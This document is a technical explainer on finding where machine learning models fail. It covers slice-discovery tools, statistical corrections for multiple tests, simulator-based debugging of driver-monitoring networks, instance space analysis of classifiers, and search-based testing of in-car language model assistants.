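Coherence is easy to ensure in a table, because a search can define every group by conditions on the columns. *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) presents an IBM tool that does this for one, two or three features at a time, using the test data and the model's predictions but not the model itself. For a categorical feature, it calculates the model's accuracy for each value. For a numeric feature, such as age, it also has to find where a suspicious range begins and ends, which it does in two main ways.

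One method uses density regions. The tool finds the shortest range that contains 90% of a feature's values, narrows it to 85%, and compares the model's accuracy on the two ranges. In a dataset of frog calls, narrowing the range of one sound feature raised the accuracy from 98.40% to 98.58%. The model must therefore have been less accurate than average on at least one of the two discarded strips, so the tool checks both. If the accuracy falls instead, the narrower range is itself a candidate for a group the model gets wrong. The tool keeps narrowing, then removes the densest range and starts again on the remaining data.

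The other way is to fit a decision tree that predicts, from up to three features, whether the model was right. The tool keeps only the branches with unusually many errors, regardless of how well the tree predicts overall. Ackerman and colleagues use at most three features because groups defined by more conditions tend to contain too few records.

Each candidate then has to pass a significance test. Suppose the model is right on K of N records in the whole test set and on k of n records in the group. If the group were a random draw from the test set, the chance of k or fewer right answers would be

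P = Σ C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), summed over x = 0, 1, …, k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a German credit dataset, the model was right on 230 of 300 records, and on 14 of the 21 with a particular credit history. A random draw of 21 would have about 16 right answers, and the chance of 14 or fewer is 0.19, so the tool rejects this group. It would have needed 12 or fewer to pass at the 5% level.

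Ackerman and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for each of seven prediction tasks. The tool reported these numbers of groups defined by one or two features:

| Task | Test records | Accuracy | Density regions | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census data) | 14,653 | 85.2% | 107 | 306 |
| Copyist of a manuscript | 6,169 | 97.9% | 46 | 773 |
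| Frog family | 2,159 | 98.0% | 429 | 1,378 |
| Frog genus | 2,159 | 96.7% | 699 | 1,640 |
| Frog species | 2,159 | 96.9% | 633 | 1,470 |
| German credit | 300 | 76.3% | 32 | 185 |
| Reoffending | 1,852 | 74.2% | 11 | 23 |

The model for frog genus made only about 70 mistakes, so the same mistakes must appear in many of the 1,640 groups. There are too many groups to investigate separately, and Ackerman and colleagues leave open how to combine those that overlap.

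The census results are easier to use. Accuracy was 79.7% for the 8,538 people aged 33 to 64, and 74.9% for the 3,019 of them who worked more than 40 hours a week. But low accuracy in a group may not be due to a flaw in the model. Few very young people earn more than $50,000 a year, so even a crude model is nearly always right about them. Incomes in middle age vary more and are harder to predict from a census form. A better model might narrow the accuracy gap, but we can't tell from these results whether such a model is possible.

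### Pruning the combinations

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of conditions that define them. If 72 attributes each had five possible values, there would be almost 7.5 million ways to combine values from three of them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) searches such combinations for groups that an image model gets wrong. A language model that can read images first proposes attributes, such as the lighting or whether something hides part of the object, and tags every image with a value for each one. The images can then be searched like rows in a table.

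The search relies on the fact that adding a condition can't make a group larger but can raise or lower the model's accuracy on it. Suppose a model is right on 85% of 120 images of white bears. It is right on 87.5% of the 40 taken at night, but on only half of the ten night images in which the bear is facing away. A search that dropped the night images because the model did well on them would never find that last group. Dropping groups for their size is safe, because if a group has fewer than ten images, so does every group inside it.

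HiBug2 therefore starts with single conditions and discards every group of fewer than ten images. It builds larger combinations only from surviving groups that share all but one condition. This was about 115 times as fast as trying every combination for groups with three conditions, and 510 times as fast for groups with four. HiBug2 then removes any group on which the model does better than on the broader groups that contain it, since the extra condition doesn't help to explain the errors.

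Chen and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 and three conditions per slice, and found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of five kinds of bear. One slice contains white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which the classifier tends to confuse with polar bears. They also compared the worst tenth of the slices across models. Four object detectors had on average 86% of these slices in common, which suggests that the images are hard for any detector. The overlap was 31% for three bear classifiers, so more of their weaknesses were probably specific to the model or its training data.

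A fixed margin doesn't account for luck in small groups. ResNet18 correctly classified about 78% of the bear pictures used to evaluate repairs. At that accuracy, a typical group of ten has a 5% chance of containing five or more errors, enough to make it an error slice. Some of the 1,086 slices probably arose this way.

Taken together, though, the slices helped in choosing new training data. When Chen and colleagues added 500 training images, giving priority to those that matched the worst slices, accuracy on a separate test set rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 randomly chosen images instead raised it to 81.7%.

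### How many groups look bad by chance

Suppose a model is normally wrong 10% of the time, and a group of 40 examples contains 8 errors, twice the usual rate. If belonging to the group made no difference, the chance of 8 or more errors would be

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(40, x) × 0.1ˣ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ˣ ≈ 0.042, summed over x = 8, 9, …, 40

This is below the usual 5% threshold, and it would be reasonable evidence of a problem if an engineer had named the group before looking at the results. But a search that tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level would produce an average of 50 false alarms even if the model were equally accurate on all of them.

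*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, where α is the significance threshold. With α at 5%, the chance is 64% after 20 tests and over 99% after 100. The chance of finding at least one failure by random testing has the same formula, with the failure rate in place of α.

Searching also exaggerates how bad the worst groups are. If 1,000 groups of 40 examples each have a true error rate of 10%, one or two will typically have 11 or more errors by chance, an observed rate of at least 27.5%. The search will rank those groups as the worst.

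Some of FreaAI's findings are open to this objection. In the German credit data, the tool reported 21-year-olds as a weak group because the model was right on only one of four, with a p-value (the chance of a result at least this bad by luck) of 0.038. The density search alone had produced 80 candidates on that dataset, so we would expect a few results like this by chance. The p-value for the census group aged 33 to 64 is about 10⁻¹¹³, which is too small to be explained by any realistic number of tests. Ackerman and colleagues call their test an initial sanity check and leave correction for multiple tests to future work.

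The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, and a group of 40 needs 14 errors to be flagged instead of 8. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also misses real problems. A group of 40 with a true error rate of 20% has a 56% chance of reaching 8 errors but only a 2% chance of reaching 14. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) describes this trade-off for slices. Its method starts from hypotheses about where the model might fail instead of testing every slice, which leaves fewer tests to correct for.

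The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the groups reported. To keep this at 5%, an engineer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k groups. Suppose 30 of 1,000 groups have p-values of at most 0.0015, which is 0.05 × 30/1,000. The procedure reports all 30, and a group of 40 now needs only 11 errors to be reported, which give a p-value of 0.00147. An engineer who has time to investigate one or two false leads among 30 may prefer this to missing most of the real ones.

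*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) notes that the procedure requires valid p-values and limits on how the tests depend on each other. Slice searches can violate both requirements. Their groups overlap, which makes the tests dependent, and a decision tree sets the edges of a range around errors that happen to lie there, so the p-value for that range is too small from the start. Counting only the candidates also understates the number of tests, because the tree has tried and rejected many other ranges.

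The engineer can avoid most of these difficulties by confirming the groups on held-out data. They split the test set in two, search one half, and write down, say, 20 groups. They then test only these 20 on the other half, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, however many groups the search examined. A group with 40 examples in the second half needs 11 errors to pass. Its error rate there is also a fair estimate, because the search did not use those examples.

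Splitting the test set leaves a rare group of 40 members with only about 20 in each half. The second half is also a valid check only once, because if the engineer adjusts the search after seeing the results and tries again, the held-out examples have become part of the search.

### Images and text without ready-made features

HiBug2 can describe a group only with the attributes that its language model generated. Another approach looks for groups before describing them. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and the search looks for errors whose embeddings are close together.

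Yu and colleagues link each image to its nearest neighbours in this space. They define a group's manifold compactness as the average number of links from a member to other members, so a group of images that are all near one another scores highly. Their method gives each image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on image i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compactness counts. The weights may not add up to more than a chosen share of the dataset, and the images with the largest weights form the slice.

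Researchers usually measure success with Precision@10. They take a dataset with a known error slice, look at the ten images that a method places most firmly in its matching slice, and calculate what share belong to the known slice. On a benchmark of 886 models and datasets, Yu and colleagues' method scored between 47% and 61% on three types of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino, the best earlier method they tested.

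A description of such a group can cover more examples than the group contains. In photographs of blond celebrities, the method found a slice on which a hair-colour classifier was right only 34% of the time, compared with 76% for all blond people. The sample images all showed men, which would suggest "blond men" as the description. But the method had favoured images with high losses, so the classifier may do better on other blond men. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that when a model does badly on a discovered slice, it often doesn't do badly on the complete group the slice seems to represent. An engineer can check by calculating the error rate on every blond man in the test set.

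Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start from the description instead. Their method is for object detectors, whose errors often depend on how objects relate to each other. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and captions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits the hypothesis. The method keeps a hypothesis if the detector's error rate rises as the fit improves. On a benchmark of slices defined by experts, it reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also produced 102 slices to HiBug2's 3,666, so there are far fewer slices to read and far fewer statistical tests to correct for.

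Its standard test takes the steepest rise found in any stretch of the ranked objects. A stretch may contain as few as five objects, so a steep rise can easily occur by chance. A version based on rank correlation and significance tests did equally well, and its results remained stable after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The benchmark is easier than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced every detector error outside the experts' slices with the correct answer. This removed the scattered mistakes that cause false alarms in practice.

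None of these methods examines how the model reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then derive the label from those predictions alone. It finds the concepts that most affect the label, groups misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts, and names the concepts that distinguish each group. When the task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds, it achieved a Precision@10 of 0.83 with one type of concept bottleneck model, compared with 0.62 for the best competing method.

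In one group, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. An engineer can directly test whether the label depends on the size prediction by changing that prediction inside the model. This doesn't explain why the model misjudged the size. The method also needs a suitable model and labelled concepts. It groups only misclassified images, so calculating a group's error rate requires finding the similar images that the model got right.

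*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for text that relies on a human annotator. The algorithm chooses a comment, the annotator says whether it belongs to the slice, and a small classifier learns from the answers which other comments belong. The most effective strategies chose the comments the classifier was least certain about, much as bisection tests the midpoint. In an experiment on toxic comments, a classifier using the internal representations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B recognised one slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. People had already defined the slices, such as comments about women or comments that drew a "disagree" reaction. The experiment therefore measured how few labels the method needs to learn to recognise a group, and did not test whether it can discover an unknown weakness.

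### Rebuilding failures in a simulator

A test set of photographs may contain only a handful of images with a suspected problem, and the engineer can't get more on demand. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, get around this by recreating the failures in a simulator. Their method, SEDE, is for networks trained on both simulated and real images. They tested it with IEE, the company that made the emergency brake, on two networks that classify the pose of a driver's head and one that locates 27 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes.

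The simulators draw a face from settings for the angle of the head, the position of the lamp and camera, and so on. If the failing images had come from a simulator, a decision tree could have related the failures to these settings directly. Real photographs have no such settings, so SEDE has to find simulated equivalents:

1. **Cluster the failing images.** For each real photograph that the network gets wrong, SEDE calculates a heatmap of how much each part of an internal layer contributed to the answer. It groups photographs with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they fail for the same reason.
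2. **Search the simulator for similar images.** Three genetic searches run for each cluster. The first looks for 25 varied images whose heatmaps fall within the cluster. The second looks for an image close to each of these that the network gets wrong. The third looks for an image close to each failure that the network gets right.
3. **Learn rules over the settings.** An algorithm compares the failing and passing images and writes rules such as "the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34° to one side".
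4. **Generate more images and retrain.** The simulator draws new images that match the rules, and the network trains on them together with earlier images.

In the first search, an image's fitness depends on its distance from the cluster's most central photograph, divided by the cluster's radius. While this ratio is above 1, the image is outside the cluster and the search tries to lower the ratio. Once the image is inside, the search tries to make it less like the other images. Without this variety, all the images might happen to show people with blue eyes, and the rules would include eye colour for no good reason.

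The third search gives each failure a passing neighbour, and these boundary pairs help the rule learner set accurate thresholds. But if everyone in a cluster is looking up, the passing neighbours probably are too, so upward gaze doesn't separate failures from passes and the rule learner leaves it out. For each setting missing from the rules, SEDE therefore adds the range of values found among the failures.

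The real photographs formed 31 clusters. SEDE found simulated images for 27 of them, and images that made the network fail for 26. Fahmy and colleagues think that one cluster may have been caused by jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. Images count as similar here if the network processes them in a similar way, whether or not they look alike. For the two head-pose networks, the simulated images were on average 81% and 55% closer to the centre of their cluster than other simulated failures were. For the facial-points network they were only 25% closer, so the link between its clusters and the simulated images is weaker.

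### What a simulator adds to a slice

For each of the 26 clusters, Fahmy and colleagues drew 500 new images with random settings inside the range of the rules, and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy on 500 random simulated images:

| Network | Random images | Images matching the rules, by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
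| Facial points | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 clusters. SEDE learned the rules before these images were drawn, so this is confirmation on new data. Each group also has 500 examples, whereas a photograph collection might have a dozen. After correction for 26 tests, all 25 reported p-values pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the weakest only narrowly (0.047 against a limit of 0.048), and 21 pass the stricter Bonferroni threshold.

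The comparison is also stronger evidence than an association in a fixed dataset. The computer chose the settings at random within each range, so they could not have been correlated with a hidden property of the photographs, such as a shared camera. Within the simulator, the combination of settings in a rule therefore lowers the network's accuracy.

The result still doesn't show which setting in the combination matters. Suppose a rule requires both a turned head and a lamp at a low angle. An engineer could redraw the same 500 images with the lamp overhead and everything else unchanged, then count how many answers became right or wrong. At 20 seconds an image, the simpler simulator would need less than three hours. If accuracy hardly changed, the low lamp only coincided with the errors. The head's angle is harder to test this way for the head-pose networks, because turning the head can also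 change the correct answer. Fahmy and colleagues did not run experiments that changed one setting at a time.

Whether the rules also hold for real faces is a separate matter, and here the evidence comes from retraining. Fahmy and colleagues added 50 images per cluster to the training data and measured accuracy on the real photographs. For comparison, they added the same number of random simulated images, or random images selected by HUDD, their earlier method, for being closest to the clusters:

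| Network | Original | Random | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

Random images made two of the networks worse, so extra simulated images do not help by themselves. SEDE's images improved all three, which suggests its rules describe conditions that also cause errors in real photographs.

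The size of the gains is less certain. The improvement was measured on the same test photographs whose failures had guided the search. Each figure is also an average over networks that were each chosen as the best of three retraining attempts, based on their results on those photographs. All the methods benefited from this selection, so it affects the comparison between them less than the absolute gains. For head pose, the 500 test photographs all show one person, and the real training photographs all show one other person. Some of what SEDE learned to correct may be particular to the face in the test photographs, and checking this would require photographs of other people.

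## Whole datasets as test cases: which dataset properties defeat a classifier

Someone choosing a learning algorithm for a new problem has a table of data but no trained model to examine, and wants to know which algorithms are likely to do badly on that data. The system under test is now the learning algorithm, and each test is a complete dataset. The tester trains the algorithm on part of the dataset and measures its error on the rest.

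Researchers usually compare algorithms by their average results on a standard collection of datasets, which can hide weaknesses, as the pedestrian detector's 95% did. Instance space analysis instead plots each dataset as a point on a map and marks the region where each algorithm does well, called its footprint. Kate Smith-Miles and her co-workers developed the method for optimisation problems such as graph colouring. *Instance spaces for machine learning classification* (Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to classifiers.

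### Where the better choice switches

A map with one dimension is enough to show the idea. Suppose a tester runs two algorithms on five datasets and measures one property, class overlap, as the share of rows whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class:

| Class overlap | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 17.5% | 16% |
| 0.35 | 22.5% | 18% |
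| 0.50 | 30% | 21% |

B has a lower average error than A, 16.2% compared with 18%, but A is better on the first two datasets. If p is the overlap, the errors follow the lines 5 + 50p for A and 11 + 20p for B. The lines cross at p = 0.2, so A is better below that value and B is better above it.

The footprints also depend on what counts as good performance. With an error limit of 20%, A's footprint runs from 0 to 0.3 and B's from 0 to 0.45, so B looks more robust. With a limit of 10%, A's footprint runs from 0 to 0.1 and B has none. In *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, a later guide to the method, Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the definition of good performance "somewhat arbitrary" and warn that it strongly influences the results.

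### From 509 properties to a map

Muñoz and colleagues collected 235 datasets, 210 of them from the UCI repository, the public collection that most machine learning researchers use. They ran ten algorithms, including decision trees, support vector machines and random forests, on each dataset with default settings. They started with 509 candidate dataset properties, far too many to interpret.

To narrow these down, they listed 12 circumstances that make classification harder, such as missing values or unbalanced classes, and altered six small datasets to change one circumstance at a time. For example, they made classes easier to separate by fitting a flat boundary through the data and relabelling the rows so that each side held only one class. They then tested which properties had changed, with a Bonferroni correction for 6,108 tests. To the most responsive properties they added others that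 are common in the literature. Finally, they dropped any that had little correlation with the algorithms' errors or a correlation of 0.7 or more with another property. Ten remained:

| Aspect of the dataset | Properties |
|---|---|
| Class balance | Entropy of the class labels, which is highest when all classes are equally common |
| Information in the columns | Highest entropy of any column; average information a column shares with the class |
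| Separation of the classes | How well the best single column separates them; how well the columns do so together |
| Boundary between classes | Share of rows on the boundary; how far the boundary is from straight |
| Errors of very simple classifiers | Training error of a linear classifier; error of a decision tree with one split |
| Spread of the rows | How unevenly they are scattered |

A model given these ten numbers predicted whether each algorithm's error on a dataset would exceed 20%. It was wrong on 7% of the datasets for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 16% for linear discriminant analysis, with the other algorithms in between. Some of this accuracy is to be expected, because rows on the boundary between classes are the ones a nearest-neighbour classifier tends to get wrong, and two of the properties are themselves error rates. Such properties can help someone choose an algorithm,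 but knowing that a decision tree does badly where a one-split tree does badly explains little about why.

The next step turns ten numbers per dataset into two coordinates. If F holds the properties of all the datasets and Y the algorithms' errors, the method looks for matrices A, B and C that minimise

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF

Z holds the positions on the map. B estimates the properties from those positions and C estimates the errors, so a low total means that the map preserves both. Principal component analysis would consider only the properties, so it could arrange the datasets in a way that has little to do with difficulty. Position on the map accounted for 81% of the variation in the nearest-neighbour classifier's error, but only 37% of the variation in the error of quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points.

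To draw a footprint, Muñoz and colleagues joined the datasets on which an algorithm had an error of at most 20% into triangles. They discarded triangles that were too large, contained too few datasets, or contained too many on which the algorithm did badly. The area that remains is the footprint. They drew a second one from the datasets on which the algorithm beat the other nine. Here are five of the ten algorithms, with areas as a share of the region that the datasets occupy:

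| Algorithm | Error at most 20% | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| J48 decision tree | 63.7% | 6.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.4% | 0.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 53.1% | 5.4% |
| Random forest | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| QDA | 8.5% | 0% |

Muñoz and colleagues suggest that J48 could be considered the strongest classifier, but random forest was the best choice over more than twice as much of the map as J48 was. J48's 63.7% share of the area also isn't its chance of doing well on a new problem, because area counts every part of the map equally, however many real problems fall there.

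### A collection with little variety

The map showed more about the datasets than about the algorithms. Most algorithms succeeded and failed in similar places, although they work in very different ways. Just over half of the datasets had only two classes, and two thirds had between 100 and 2,000 rows. Large parts of the map were empty. One dataset near the top was isolated, and only J48 had an error below 20% on it. All ten algorithms had errors above 20% on the nearest datasets, so it is unclear whether J48 is strong in that region or did well on one unusual dataset.

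Muñoz and colleagues conclude that the collection isn't diverse enough to expose each algorithm's weaknesses. They accept that the algorithms may also be similar at default settings, or that the ten properties may not capture what distinguishes them. When they added 247 datasets of similar size from another repository, OpenML, most fell in areas already covered. Some filled an empty corner, so part of the gap came from which datasets researchers had been using.

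### Searching for datasets to fill the gaps

The search for new datasets uses a random generator that draws rows from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the centres and shapes of the clouds, generates a dataset, measures its properties, and scores it by its squared distance from the target, which is an empty place on the map. The search doesn't run the classifiers, so the tester finds out only afterwards whether any of them fail there.

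As a check, Muñoz and colleagues tried to imitate the iris flower data, which has 150 rows. Error rates on the imitations differed from those on the original by an average of 3 percentage points. They then kept the same numbers of rows, columns and classes but chose targets across the whole map. Many of the new datasets moved far from the iris data, but some targets could not be reached.

In *Generating custom classification datasets by targeting the instance space*, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2017) extended the generator to categorical columns. One of their targets was the position of a heart disease dataset with 43 rows, in a sparse area where the algorithms had done badly. The search got very close to it, and the algorithms' average error on the new datasets was 37.5%, so the area seems hard. For more distant targets, they found signs of a limit that depends on a dataset's size, because the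 numbers of rows and classes correlate with some of the properties. They recommend making a new dataset the same size as the real one closest to the target.

The search can therefore put new datasets in some of the gaps. Both papers leave it to future work to test whether these datasets distinguish between algorithms better than the old ones.

### Same place, different difficulty

The extended generator also produced the clearest evidence against the map. Muñoz and Smith-Miles created datasets at almost exactly the same position as the iris data, some with continuous columns and some with categorical ones:

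| Algorithm | Iris data | Continuous columns | Categorical columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDA | 1.8% | 0.6% | 66.2% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1.3% | 3.0% | 42.4% |
| J48 decision tree | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

A dataset at this point can be easy or nearly impossible for QDA to classify. Muñoz and Smith-Miles attribute this to the map's poor fit for the two discriminant methods. But the reduction from ten dimensions to two is probably only part of the reason, since the continuous datasets at the same position caused no such trouble. None of the ten properties directly records whether a column holds numbers or categories, so even all ten together might not have distinguished the continuous datasets from the others.

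Similar properties don't guarantee similar results even before the projection. *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces* compares pairs of travelling-salesman problems, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The distance between two problems' properties was not correlated with the gap in performance.

When dataset properties are correlated, it is hard to tell which one affects performance. Two properties with a correlation just below the 0.7 limit still share almost half their variation. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tables, columns with very many categories seemed to matter for performance, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for dataset size. On the 2017 map, datasets with more rows and more classes tended to be easier for most algorithms, but adding classes probably doesn't make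 a problem easier.

Muñoz and colleagues used the altered datasets only to see which properties each change affected. Running the ten algorithms on each dataset before and after the change would show whether the change itself raises their errors.

### Artificial problems and real ones

The labels in a generated table come from the generator, so nobody has to guess them, as they might with generated photographs. But the table may not resemble any problem that people need to solve. Smith-Miles and Muñoz show how much this matters with 8,199 university timetabling problems and two algorithms, one based on simulated annealing and one on tabu search. Only 21 of the problems were real, all from the University of Udine. On the map, they lay far from the randomly generated ones, which were smaller and had more clashes between teachers' classes.

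The random problems also hid the differences between the two algorithms, which tied on 68% of them. The algorithms tied on 17% of the problems that researchers generated to be more realistic and to separate them, and on three of the 21 real problems.

As in the worked example, the best algorithm for the more realistic problems switched as a property changed, in this case slack, the number of seats available minus the number needed. When teachers' classes clashed little, tabu search was best with a slack of 200 to 400, and simulated annealing was best above 400. But on problems close to the real ones, neither algorithm was consistently better.

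The switch also has little effect on the average result. Always using tabu search left an average of 949.9 conflicts per timetable, and picking the better algorithm every time would have left 948.1. A rule based on the map picked a best algorithm for 88% of the problems, compared with 74% for always using tabu search, but it avoided only one conflict per timetable on average.

### Newer models and larger collections

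Recent studies apply the same ideas to other kinds of data. *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets* (2026) predicts classifiers' accuracy from properties of image collections, such as texture and class overlap. In *Analyzing datasets under Instance Space Analysis framework*, Rodrigues, Barros and colleagues map the individual rows of a single dataset instead.

Models for tabular data now include foundation models, networks trained in advance on many datasets that can make predictions for a new table without further training. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested whether hundreds of dataset properties could explain which models do better on 51 carefully chosen datasets. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction and checks for stability, no property explained the gap between neural networks and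 tree-based models. One property was associated with the gap between foundation models and the rest, but it didn't help predict which would do better on a dataset left out of the analysis.

A third comparison, between the foundation models TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6, went better. TabICLv2 did relatively well when a table's columns could be predicted from one another, and using this property also improved predictions for left-out datasets. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Herre and colleagues selected the property using all the datasets.

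They then changed the redundancy among the columns directly. They started with a task with three informative columns and added many unrelated, useless ones, which hurt TabICLv2's performance more than TabPFN-2.6's. When they turned the useless columns into near-copies of each other, most of the gap closed. So redundancy affects the gap, at least in this artificial task.

With only 51 datasets, real effects can easily go undetected. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, used 3,030 and found no overall winner, but skewed columns favoured boosted trees, which are sequences of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They tested the models less carefully, leaving them at default or standard settings. They also kept a dataset only if at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on it. This removes tables with a wrongly identified target column,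 but it would also remove any real problem on which all four models failed badly.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) plotted classification datasets on two principal components and found that the datasets on which different algorithms performed best were mixed together. Principal components don't take performance into account, so a projection like the one Muñoz and colleagues used might have separated the datasets better. But grouping the algorithms' results directly produced no distinct clusters either.

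Some causes of failure are not in the table itself. In *Beyond IID*, foundation models did well on small tables but lost to older methods on grouped data, where a model has to make predictions for groups absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. *Beyond IID* also describes two people who use the same table of transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split into training and test rows is a fair test. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, and so has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. Any property calculated from the whole table is the same for both tasks, so they occupy the same point on the map, even though a model that does well on the first may do badly on the second.

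## Language model applications: searching over content, style and errors in requests

An application built on a language model takes ordinary text as input, and text has no ready-made variables for a search to change. Swapping words at random mostly produces nonsense. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that searches over descriptions of requests instead. A description might specify an Italian restaurant, slang and a missing word, and a language model then writes a request to match. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026) presents an extension, STELLAR-D, which looks for failures unlike those it has already found. Several of the researchers work at BMW, which supplied some of the assistants they tested.

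### From features to a request

STELLAR describes a request by its content, its style and its errors. For an in-car assistant that finds places to go, the content features include the type of venue, cuisine, price, rating and parking. The style features include politeness, slang and how indirectly the driver asks. The perturbation features add errors that might come from speech recognition or a hesitant speaker, such as a missing word, an "uh", or a word that sounds like the right one ("where eye can pay").

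Eight features with five values each give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and testing them all at five seconds each would take over 20 days. The navigation study has 11.7 million combinations, which would take almost two years, and a study of car controls has 1.87 billion, which would take almost 300 years.

The genetic search needs numbers, so STELLAR encodes each feature by its position in a list, counting from zero. If the values have a natural order, it divides the position by the length of the list. With possible ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 1/4, or 0.25. Suppose the venues are listed as hospital, bar, restaurant, and the cuisines as none, German, Indian, Italian. Two requests and their offspring then look like this:

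| Request | Venue | Cuisine | Rating | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | Restaurant | Italian | 4 | (2, 3, 0.25) |
| Parent B | Bar | German | 5 | (1, 1, 0.75) |
| Child C | Restaurant | German | 4 | (2, 1, 0.25) |
| Child D | Bar | Italian | 5 | (1, 3, 0.75) |

Here crossover has swapped the cuisines. For ordered features, crossover can also create values between the parents' values, such as a rating of 4.5. Unordered features such as cuisine are only swapped whole, because the midpoint between two cuisines is meaningless. In this list, for example, the value halfway between German and Italian is Indian. After crossover, mutation might change the restaurant into a bakery.

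Before writing the request, STELLAR applies rules that remove contradictions, such as a choice of cuisine at a hospital. It then puts the features into a prompt for the generator model, GPT-4o-mini, with ten example requests and a limit of 12 words. For child C, the generator might write "Direct me to a German restaurant, rated at least 4". STELLAR sends this to the assistant, scores the reply, and uses NSGA-II's Pareto ranking to choose which requests to keep.

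### When a reply counts as a failure

A navigation reply gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the search tries to lower both. For the response score, a judge model gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for relevance, conciseness and offering a next step. These count for 55%, 30% and 15%, weights that the researchers fitted to ratings by ten people at BMW. The content score compares the suggested venue's data with the requested features without using the judge, giving the type of venue a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

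Suppose the assistant answers child C by suggesting an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4. The venue type and rating are right but the cuisine is wrong, so the content score is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which is just enough to pass. This assumes that STELLAR divides by the total weight, as a scale from 0 to 1 requires. If the judge detects the mistake and gives 1 point for relevance and 2 for the rest, the response score is 0.275 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.725 and the test fails, but it passes if the judge doesn't detect the mistake.

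The same error would cause a failure on content alone if the driver had asked only for a German restaurant, because the score would be 2/3. Each extra condition the assistant meets makes the wrong cuisine count for less.

A correct answer can also fail the threshold. A reply that fully meets the request but is slightly wordy and offers no next step scores 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. BMW may well want to know about such replies, but they are a different problem from replies that name a restaurant that doesn't exist, and a total count of failures combines the two.

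### Searching for failures unlike earlier ones

STELLAR tends to cluster its tests where it has already found failures, as the genetic searches for collisions did. STELLAR-D counteracts this by keeping an archive of past failures and regularly adding new requests, both techniques adapted from DeepJanus.

To compare requests, it turns each text into an embedding. Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, a follow-up study of longer conversations, give STELLAR's distance as

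d = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

where the cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they don't. A request's distance from the archive is its distance from the nearest request there. If its similarities to three archived failures are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the distances are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, so it scores 0.15. STELLAR-D treats this as another objective, which it tries to raise while lowering the quality scores. A new failure enters the archive only if its distance is above 0.2, so this one would stay out.

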